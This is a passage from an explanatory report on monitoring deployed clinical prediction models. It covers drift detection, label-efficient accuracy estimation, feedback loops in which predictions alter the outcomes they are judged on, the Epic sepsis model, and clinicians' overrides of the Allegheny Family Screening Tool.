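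Sequential tests avoid this by working like a betting game. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and bets every day that something has changed. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 if that day's p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bet is fair, since 1.5 and 0.5 average 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check every day, raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% or less. Eight p-values below 0.5 in a row would be enough to raise the alarm, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process. In practice, sequential tests use earlier data to set the bets.

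Farran built PITMonitor to detect changes in calibration. It is useful only once outcomes begin to arrive. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the model's predicted range and ranks that position among the earlier ones. As long as calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely, and PITMonitor uses a betting-based test to detect any departure from this.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of the streams. A detector that applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a moving window did so in 97%, and the Page-Hinkley detector in 99.6%. Farran ran all seven with their default settings. A careful user could probably improve on the worst figures, but many teams use the defaults.

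ADWIN, an older detector that adapts the length of its window, performed best. It had false alarms in 0.9% of streams and detected an abrupt change after 27 cases on average, compared with 77 for PITMonitor. When the change began in one region of the data and spread, ADWIN needed 115 cases and PITMonitor 1,919. Unlike PITMonitor, ADWIN has no guaranteed limit on false alarms over an unlimited period, so they could accumulate in a longer stream. For a hospital that reviews its monitoring every year, PITMonitor's guarantee may not justify the slower detection.

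PITMonitor's guarantee also assumes that cases before a change are independent draws from one stable distribution, which is often untrue in hospitals. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists conformal test martingales, a related set of tools, as promising for monitoring deployed AI. Dolin and colleagues object that such methods generally require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Two patients on one ward may share an infection, and patients in January differ from patients in July, so an ordinary winter could set off the alarm.

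### Estimating accuracy without labels

If the model is well calibrated, its scores add up to the expected number of patients who deteriorate, so the hospital can use them to estimate the model's performance on the day of admission. Suppose the scores of the 1,000 flagged patients add up to 250 and those of all 10,000 admissions add up to 500. The hospital can then expect 25% of flagged patients to go to intensive care, and the flags to catch half (250 ÷ 500) of the patients who deteriorate.

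For a model that chooses among categories, the equivalent is the average confidence, meaning the average probability that the model gives to its chosen category. Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so an analyst has to correct this figure first with labelled validation data. Suppose the model was right in 80% of validation cases, with an average confidence of 88%. There are three common corrections:

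- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that the average confidence in validation becomes 80%.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the excess of 8 points. If the average confidence on new data is 82%, the estimated accuracy is 74%.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the level that 80% of the validation cases exceed, say 0.70. If only 72% of new cases exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

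Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested all three methods on images. They used artificially corrupted everyday photographs from two collections, and pictures of skin lesions from seven sources not used in training. Across 197 shifts, the estimated accuracy differed from the true accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points with temperature scaling, 10.4 with difference of confidences and 4.4 with the threshold method.

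They then fitted a separate correction for each category. A single correction can leave a model overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones, even when the overall average is right. Separate corrections reduced the threshold method's error to 3.5 points, or to 2.9 with temperature scaling applied first.

Those errors are small enough for an early warning. But accuracy is a poor measure for the hospital, because a model that predicted nobody would deteriorate would be right 95% of the time. The hospital cares more about sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients that the model catches. Li and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity were off by an average of 20.4 points with the usual corrections and 15.0 with separate ones. With errors that large, a hospital couldn't distinguish a model that catches half the deteriorating patients from one that catches a third.

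Another method, importance weighting, estimates accuracy from old labelled cases, giving more weight to the kinds of patient who have become more common. In the age example, each old patient under 50 counts as 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 of a patient, and each patient of 75 or over counts as 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. If the model was right for 95% of the youngest group, 90% of the middle group and 80% of the oldest, its overall accuracy was 90.5% with the old mix of ages, and the estimate for the new mix is 89%.

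*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that only P(x) has changed, and not P(y given x). Suppose that a new virus makes 300 more patients a month deteriorate, spread evenly over the admissions, and that their inputs at admission show no sign of it. About 30 of them are flagged by chance. The model now flags 280 of the 800 patients who deteriorate, or 35%, but the scores are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50%. No correction fitted to last year's labels can help, because the missing information is in this year's outcomes.

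### Harmless drift and invisible failures

In their review, Leest and colleagues found that practitioners know a shift in the data does not always harm a model, and that a model can fail without one. Experiments have now produced clear cases of both.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on general internal medicine records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. The data drifted, but the model's performance fell little or not at all, so an alarm would have been unnecessary. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included more and more patients from other age groups, performance dropped clearly, and every detector they tried flagged the drop.

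The paper's own detector, D3M, is designed to react only to harmful changes. It samples many slightly different versions of the model's final layer, all consistent with the training data. These versions mostly agree with the model on familiar patients, but disagree with it more on patients for whom the training data give little guidance. D3M measures the largest disagreement in a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it is unusually high compared with batches of old ones. In the test on half-year periods after 2018, it raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods.

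Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight detectors on three datasets in which the model was known to have got worse. They set the permitted false alarm rate at 10%. The table shows the share of real deteriorations that six of the detectors found in batches of 50 cases.

| Detector | What it compares | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | The model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
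| Deep kernel test | Inputs, through a learned measure of similarity | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier test | Old and new cases, through a trained classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | Predictions of several separately trained models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Disagreement among models retrained to disagree | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement among versions of the final layer | 69% | 74% | 99% |

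The classifier test was the best detector on the heart disease records but useless on photographs, where it raised an alarm less often than the permitted rate of false alarms. A vendor's figures for one kind of data are therefore weak evidence of performance on another. Batches of ten were too small for most purposes. At that size, no detector found more than 38% of the deteriorations in the heart disease records.

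The methods based on disagreement were the most consistent, but they are harder to install. Detectron needs the training data and further training during use. D3M needs neither, but it only works on a model with a special final layer, which a hospital can't add to a product it has bought. D3M's results also varied widely between runs on the heart disease records, with a standard deviation of 33 points around the 69%.

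The opposite case, a failure with no visible drift, is easy to construct. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a simulation with credit data. When the simulation changed only whether borrowers defaulted, not their details, every label-free measure stayed exactly at its baseline value in every period. When it changed incomes and debts, the measures moved by the same amount whether or not it also reversed up to 20% of the default labels. These results were inevitable because the measures are calculated only from inputs and predictions, and the paper presents them as a check on the method. They also show why a drift dashboard can't prove that a model is accurate.

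Before that simulation added any drift, the stability index for the scores was already 1.03, four times the usual limit for a substantial change, and the monitor's severity reading was "critical". Adding drift in the inputs raised the index to 1.21, but the severity reading could not reflect the change because it was already "critical".

A hospital can miss a failure even after the outcomes arrive if it looks at the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 in the training data from 2016 and 2017 to an average of 0.875 over the next six years. Over the same period, the average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with the worst results between 2020 and 2022. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients,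 but a bed manager adds up their probabilities to estimate how many beds are needed, and that total can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

### Making a few labels go further

The hospital can detect a change in P(y given x) only with labels, so it needs to know how few it can manage with. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should be treated as a statistical problem. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians mostly check performance by hand, at irregular intervals, and look only at averages. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have been harmed.

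Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use formal tests with known error rates instead. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it set in advance on clinical grounds. If the baseline sensitivity is 50% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the second test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that sensitivity is below 45%. If the model fails this test, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects labels for them.

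If the hospital uses only inputs for the first test, a new virus that doesn't change the inputs would never trigger the second. Dolin and colleagues include a test for changes in P(y given x), but it needs labels too. The hospital should therefore label a small random sample every month, whether or not anything seems to have changed.

They also propose marking each labelled prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed. This could reveal that errors have become rarer among young patients and more common among patients on dialysis, even if the average error rate has stayed the same.

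Dolin and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they report no hospital trial of the whole scheme. They assume that patients within each period are independent, and they don't cover language models. The main alternative to their scheme is continual learning, in which the model updates itself as data arrive. They reject it for clinical use because it needs frequent labels and because nobody can audit a model that keeps changing. That seems right for a deterioration model, whose developer must be able to identify which version made a given prediction.

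A substitute that arrives sooner can reduce the number of labels needed. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The hospital could count emergency calls to a patient's bedside. These substitutes are noisy, and their relationship to the real outcome can change over time.

The hospital can also choose which cases to label. Errors are more common where the model is uncertain, so a physician who reviews those cases finds more errors per hour. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines estimates of accuracy with targeted labelling of this kind. The hospital must then correct for its choice. Suppose the model is uncertain about 1,000 of the 10,000 admissions. A physician reviews 150 of these and finds 30 errors (20%), then reviews 150 of the other 9,000 and finds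 3 (2%). Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 33 ÷ 300, or 11%. Weighting each sample by the size of its group gives the right answer, which is far lower:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

A second model can stretch the labels further by providing provisional ones. Suppose a language model checks 3,000 discharge letters that another model drafted, and finds errors in 8%. A physician reads 200 further letters and finds errors in 10%, while the checking model finds errors in only 7% of the same 200. It therefore misses about 3 points, and the corrected estimate is

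8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Because the physician's 200 letters show how far off the checking model is, even a poor model doesn't bias the estimate. If the model is good, the estimate is more precise than one based on those letters alone.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a sequential test, so a team can check the result as often as it likes. At each step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In a test on photographs that gradually became noisier, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm.

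A similar test used a small language model that answered questions, which became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when using true labels alone. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest checking model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

The gains are modest, cutting the delay by roughly an eighth to a fifth in the main comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly generous 25% chance of a false alarm in their standard settings. The delays are long partly because their monitor tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a model that has worked well for a year can do badly for some time before the average rises noticeably. The hospital could restart the average every quarter, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

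## Measuring accuracy when predictions change the outcomes

Labels record what happened to patients after the ward teams had seen the flags. The hospital flags patients so that somebody will treat them early, and a patient who stays well because of that treatment gets the same label as one who was never in danger. The model's outputs therefore influence the data that people later use to judge or retrain it, which is called a feedback loop.

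### How a useful model comes to look worse

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients flagged in a month would deteriorate without early treatment, and that treatment prevents half of these cases, so only 150 deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, has fallen to 15% from 30% in a test period when nobody saw the scores, although the model flags the same patients. If treatment prevented nine cases in ten, precision would be 3%.

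Other measures change too. Here another 200 patients deteriorate among the 9,000 whom the model does not flag.

| Measure | Nobody sees the flags | Ward teams act on the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Sensitivity | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 350 (43%) |
| Specificity | 8,800 of 9,500 (92.6%) | 8,800 of 9,650 (91.2%) |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 8,800 of 9,000 (97.8%) | 8,800 of 9,000 (97.8%) |

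Only the last row stays the same. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this measure is unaffected as long as the model influences care only through its flags. So if deteriorations among unflagged patients rise from 200 to 300 a month, the hospital can't attribute the rise to successful treatment.

In one simulation, a model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The model's true accuracy never changed, but its measured sensitivity was then about 40% below the true value, and its measured precision about 65% below.

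Calibration is just as ambiguous. If staff successfully treat the patients with high scores, those scores will look too high, and the calibration slope will drop below 1. Kopanitsa found such a drop in System A, the real deterioration model, and good care could explain part of it.

### What a retrained model learns

A team that sees precision halve may retrain the model on recent records. The new model would learn that patients like the flagged ones have a 15% risk, which is true only while somebody treats them early.

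Suppose 180 of the 200 deteriorations among unflagged patients come from one group of 1,000 people, an 18% risk. The retrained model ranks this group above the patients it used to flag, and flags them instead. Early treatment halves the new group's deteriorations to 90, but the original group is no longer treated early, and its deteriorations rise from 150 back to 300. The monthly total rises from 350 to 410. The next set of records shows a risk of 30% for the original group and 9% for the new one, so retraining again would switch the flags back. A real team would probably mix old and new records, which would reduce the swings, but the model would still underestimate the risk of the patients whom treatment helps most.

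Repeated retraining can also settle on a poor answer. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, in a system where a higher score leads to more treatment. The score might stabilise at 30%, where it prompts just enough treatment to bring the risk down to 30%. It would then be accurate, but the patient would get less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

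*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated such effects with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulations varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. The results span wide ranges because they depend on these two factors, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single round of retraining, so it raised more false alarms. Models also affected each other. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two came into use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

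Retraining can work well when nobody has acted on the predictions. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. That simulation replayed old records, so the model could not have influenced the outcomes. Developers of a live model can't rule out that influence, a problem that *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises for a national risk score in Scotland. General practitioners could already see version 3 and act on it when the developers prepared version 4.

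### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can also look accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people who would benefit from it.

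Suppose the centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. If the centre stops treating the second group, only 20 of them survive, so 20 more people die. The model's AUROC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. The answer depends on whom the staff treated before the model was deployed and whom they treat now.

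| Before the model, staff treated | With the model, staff treat | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |

The invented hospital belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. However, the proof assumes that patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic and that the mix of patients stays the same. In a real hospital, AUROC could also fall because the model has got worse. The table gives a good reason not to switch off a model merely because its AUROC has dropped, but it can't establish that the model is helping.

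More surprisingly, the paper shows that, under similar assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 deteriorated before anyone acted on the scores, and 30% still do afterwards, then either their treatment has not changed or the change has no effect.

Retraining can lock in a harmful prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule under which doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. ECMO is a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model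 predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital has no data that could show this.

### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

A bank sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, so it can measure its model's accuracy only on people the model rated as safe. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

Medicine has an older version of the problem, called verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test result can determine whether a patient gets a definitive examination such as a biopsy. Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Doctors biopsy all 100 who test positive and find the disease in 60. They biopsy only 90 of the 900 who test negative and find it in nine. Among people who had a biopsy, the test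 detected 60 of 69 cases, a sensitivity of 87%. But if the disease is as common among the 810 people who had no biopsy as among the 90 who tested negative and had one, the test missed another 81 cases, and its true sensitivity is 60 out of 150, or 40%.

This correction works only if the 90 people resemble the other 810. If doctors chose them because they had worrying symptoms, the disease is probably rarer among the rest. Choosing them at random would avoid this bias. A bank can similarly lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

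### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known real case is the Epic sepsis model, which the University of Michigan switched off in 2020. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model after its release in 2018. A University of Michigan team published an independent validation in 2021, which covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

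The dispute that followed was partly about the labels. The Michigan team used criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic had used billing records, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when the clinician intervened. Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which would increase false positives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues later suggested in a 2023 preprint of their paper that a low AUROC like Michigan's can also result from a model that prevents the outcomes it predicts.

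A second Michigan study found that clinicians' actions could make the model look better than it was. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the order raises the score, an evaluation will count the higher score as an early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

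To remove this effect, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked at when each prediction was made in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
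|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Random scores would achieve an AUROC of 0.5, so by this measure the model's predictions were useless until a clinician had acted. The evaluation is severe because it leaves the model with less data and because a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. But it matches the purpose of an early warning, and in 85% of the sepsis cases the order came before the patient met the criteria.

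In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients. Both findings could be true, since a hospital that installs alerts may also reorganise its sepsis care around them.

These results concern the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune with its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician's first relevant order, so the new version depends much less on clinicians having already acted. False alarms remain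 common, since only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis when thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

For the new figures, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated doesn't appear as a miss. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then confirm it, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and that the old version had already been sending alerts. This makes a sudden distortion unlikely, but the old alerts may have been influencing the labels all along.

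### Withholding flags at random

Hiding some flags at random is the most direct way to learn what would have happened without them. The invented hospital could hide 100 of its 1,000 monthly flags and give those patients its usual care. If about 30 of them deteriorate, the model's precision is still about 30%. The hospital can also retrain the model on these patients, counting each one ten times so that they represent all 1,000.

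If the hospital had shown those 100 flags, 15 of the patients would have deteriorated instead of 30. Over a year, hiding 1,200 flags would let the hospital measure precision to within about 2.6 percentage points, but would lead to 180 extra deteriorations. Hiding only 2% of the flags would lead to 36 extra deteriorations and measure precision to within about six points.

The ethical objection is that these patients lose a benefit so that the hospital can learn something. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows stronger over time, because clinicians build the model into their routines and it becomes part of the standard of care. A patient without a flag may then get less attention than they would have before the hospital had the model.

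Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that giving everyone a score also harms patients, because without a group unaffected by the score, every update is biased and the whole population gets worse predictions. Withholding scores limits the harm to a small group, who still receive the best care available without one. Under their assumptions, the total harm from withholding grows more slowly than the population, while the harm from never updating, or from retraining on affected records, grows at least in proportion to it. They accept that this argument fails where it is intolerable for even one person to go without a score, and consider withholding easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

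They also estimated how many people to hold out for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the size doesn't have to be exact. The calculation relied partly on synthetic data.

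The reply is strongest when nobody yet knows whether the flags help, as in the first months of use. If the hospital already knows that acting on a flag halves the risk of intensive care, hiding the flags for its sickest patients is very hard to defend. It could instead randomise only near the cut-off. The patients ranked 901 to 1,100 have similar risks, and the hospital can flag only 100 of them anyway. Choosing those 100 by lottery would cause few, if any, extra deteriorations, because the ward teams would treat the same number of people. The comparison would show how well the flags work for borderline patients but would give no direct evidence about patients with the highest scores.

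### Adjusting for treatment without withholding flags

Measuring accuracy only among untreated patients can be misleading, because ward teams don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose they treat 800 of 1,000 flagged patients and leave 200 who look well, of whom 20 deteriorate. Precision among those 200 is 10%, although it would be 30% across all 1,000 if nobody had been treated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring this selection can cause false alarms, because untreated patients are disproportionately those with low predicted risk.

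Causal methods try to correct for the selection. In one of them, inverse propensity weighting, the analyst estimates how likely each patient was to receive treatment. If ward teams treat 80% of patients with certain vital signs, each untreated patient of that kind counts as five. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. This assumption is false if a nurse treats a patient because of grey skin that nobody recorded, and the hospital can't test the assumption from the records alone. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind, so it fails when staff treat every flagged patient.

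Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared monitoring methods in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned readmission. The treatment was a follow-up appointment, which clinicians could schedule in response to the prediction. A monitor that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a change in the model's performance and sometimes among the slowest. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the most sensitive one checked whether predictions had become overconfident in any group of patients. It did not need inverse weights, but its result is harder to interpret than a fall in precision. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the change affected the less common treatment option.

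Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses the effect of the treatment itself. For precision, the formula is

corrected precision = observed precision − (change in the overall outcome rate caused by the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

At the hospital, the model has lowered the rate of deterioration from 5% to 3.5%, a change of −0.015, and it flags 10% of patients. The corrected precision is 0.15 + 0.015 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30, which is the true value. The hospital can't observe the 5% rate directly while the model is in use, so it has to estimate the change from how many more patients now receive treatment and how well the treatment works.

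The answer is accurate only if that estimate is. If the hospital assumes that treatment prevents a third of deteriorations among flagged patients, it will conclude that 225 would have deteriorated without treatment and that precision is 22.5%. If it assumes two thirds, it will get 45%. The method also requires a single prediction per patient and a model that influences care only through its alerts, so it doesn't suit the Epic model, which produces a new score every few minutes.

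Simply adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse. Sicker patients are more likely to receive treatment, so an ordinary model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk and raise the score of a patient whom treatment has just made safer. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment plan, ideally using data from randomised trials.

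### Measuring what happens to patients

The hospital can also check whether fewer patients have deteriorated since it introduced the model. A drop from 500 cases a month to 350 is far too large to be chance, but a mild winter or a new antibiotic policy could have contributed. A lack of improvement would also be hard to interpret, because the model may be inaccurate, the staff may not trust it, or the hospital may have no effective treatment to offer.

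In a cluster-randomised trial, some wards or hospitals receive the model and others don't. Outside influences such as the weather affect both groups, so the comparison accounts for them. The trial measures the benefit of the whole system, including how staff respond. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. A trial also can't detect a decline in accuracy after it ends, so the hospital would still need to monitor the model.

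Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations, which can help explain a fall in precision. If ward teams treated most flagged patients promptly, the treatment may have prevented the outcomes the model predicted. If they ignored most of the flags, successful treatment can't explain much of the fall, and the hospital should look for a fault.

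## Collecting observations from the people who use the predictions

A nurse who dismisses a model's flag usually has a reason, such as that the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, but the hospital's log will contain only the dismissal unless somebody asks why. Users may also be the only people watching the model. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a survey of 188 practitioners that found that most models in production have no monitoring.

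The hospital can collect what its staff notice in five main ways.

| Channel | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with a reason | Flags that staff disagree with when they decide | Errors that staff go along with | Under a minute each |
| Report on a single case | Anything odd, including a missing flag or a broken display | Errors that nobody notices or has time to report | A few minutes each |
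| Regular case review | Errors that nobody reported, if the cases are random | Rare errors, and facts missing from the record | About ten minutes a case for an expert |
| Interview or observation | Workarounds, misunderstandings and pressure from managers | How common each problem is | Up to an hour |
| Audit led by users | Patterns across many cases that developers didn't think to test | Problems that affect other groups of users | An hour or more, plus training |

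A nurse can override the model by deciding that a flagged patient needs no extra attention, or by calling a doctor to a patient the model didn't flag. If the hospital asks for a reason only when someone dismisses a flag, it will miss the second kind of override. It can find those by matching emergency calls with its log of scores, which takes none of the nurses' time.

Nurses' reasons for not acting on a prediction are easier to count if they choose from a short list, with space for a comment. Reports of "wrong data" should go to an engineer the same day. "Treatment already started" may mean that the model was right but too late to help. To report a single case, nurses need a button on the score screen and room for a sentence of explanation. A chatbot's thumbs-down button collects the same kind of report with less detail.

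In a case review, a nurse, a physician and a data scientist can look at a patient together. The hospital should review some cases that staff found odd, which suggest what might be wrong, and some chosen at random. It should keep the two sets of results apart because only the random cases show how often the model fails.

User-led audits suit questions about patterns. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit a model that rates online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a small number of comments. A tool called IndieLabel then predicted how that person would rate many more, and showed where these predictions differed from the model's ratings. The participants found problems that expert audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention, such as high toxicity ratings for slurs that marginalised communities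 have reclaimed. A hospital can't copy the method exactly, because a patient's deterioration is not a matter of opinion. It could still give nurses a tool for searching old cases by ward, age or diagnosis, so they can check their suspicions themselves.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the most detailed evidence about overrides comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody phones the county's hotline about a child, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. According to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

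The first version also predicted whether the hotline would receive another report about the child. The screen showed the highest score that any child in the case received on either prediction. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the case got a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

Faulty database queries, discovered some time after the launch, had been returning zeros for some inputs, so call screeners had seen some wrong scores. The fault accidentally created a situation that would have been unethical to set up as an experiment, because the cases were real.

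De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on the screen. They excluded cases that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were already under investigation, which left 11,802 hotline reports.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but they selected cases differently. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

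However, they were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases shown with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those in which the label was wrong. The 66% includes the wrong labels, so the difference between correct and wrong labels was somewhat larger than nine points.

The contrast was stronger when the score on the screen was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After an investigation, the county opened a case for services for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. A different worker makes the decision to open a case after visiting the family, so it is a partly independent sign that the call screeners had chosen well.

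These results support letting workers override a score, although this protected against only some of the errors. Workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, though some of those may have warranted investigation for other reasons. Workers also showed no clear sign of correcting for scores that were too high but below the top range.

Workers can also override a score without recognising a technical fault. The tool showed the call screeners only a number, but they could read the original records and listen to the caller, so they could reach a sensible decision without knowing that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if they had also seen the model's inputs, but that they might equally have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records. The invented hospital could display the laboratory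 values that the model received, on a few wards at first, and see whether nurses report more faults.

### What the call screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. They listened to 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions.

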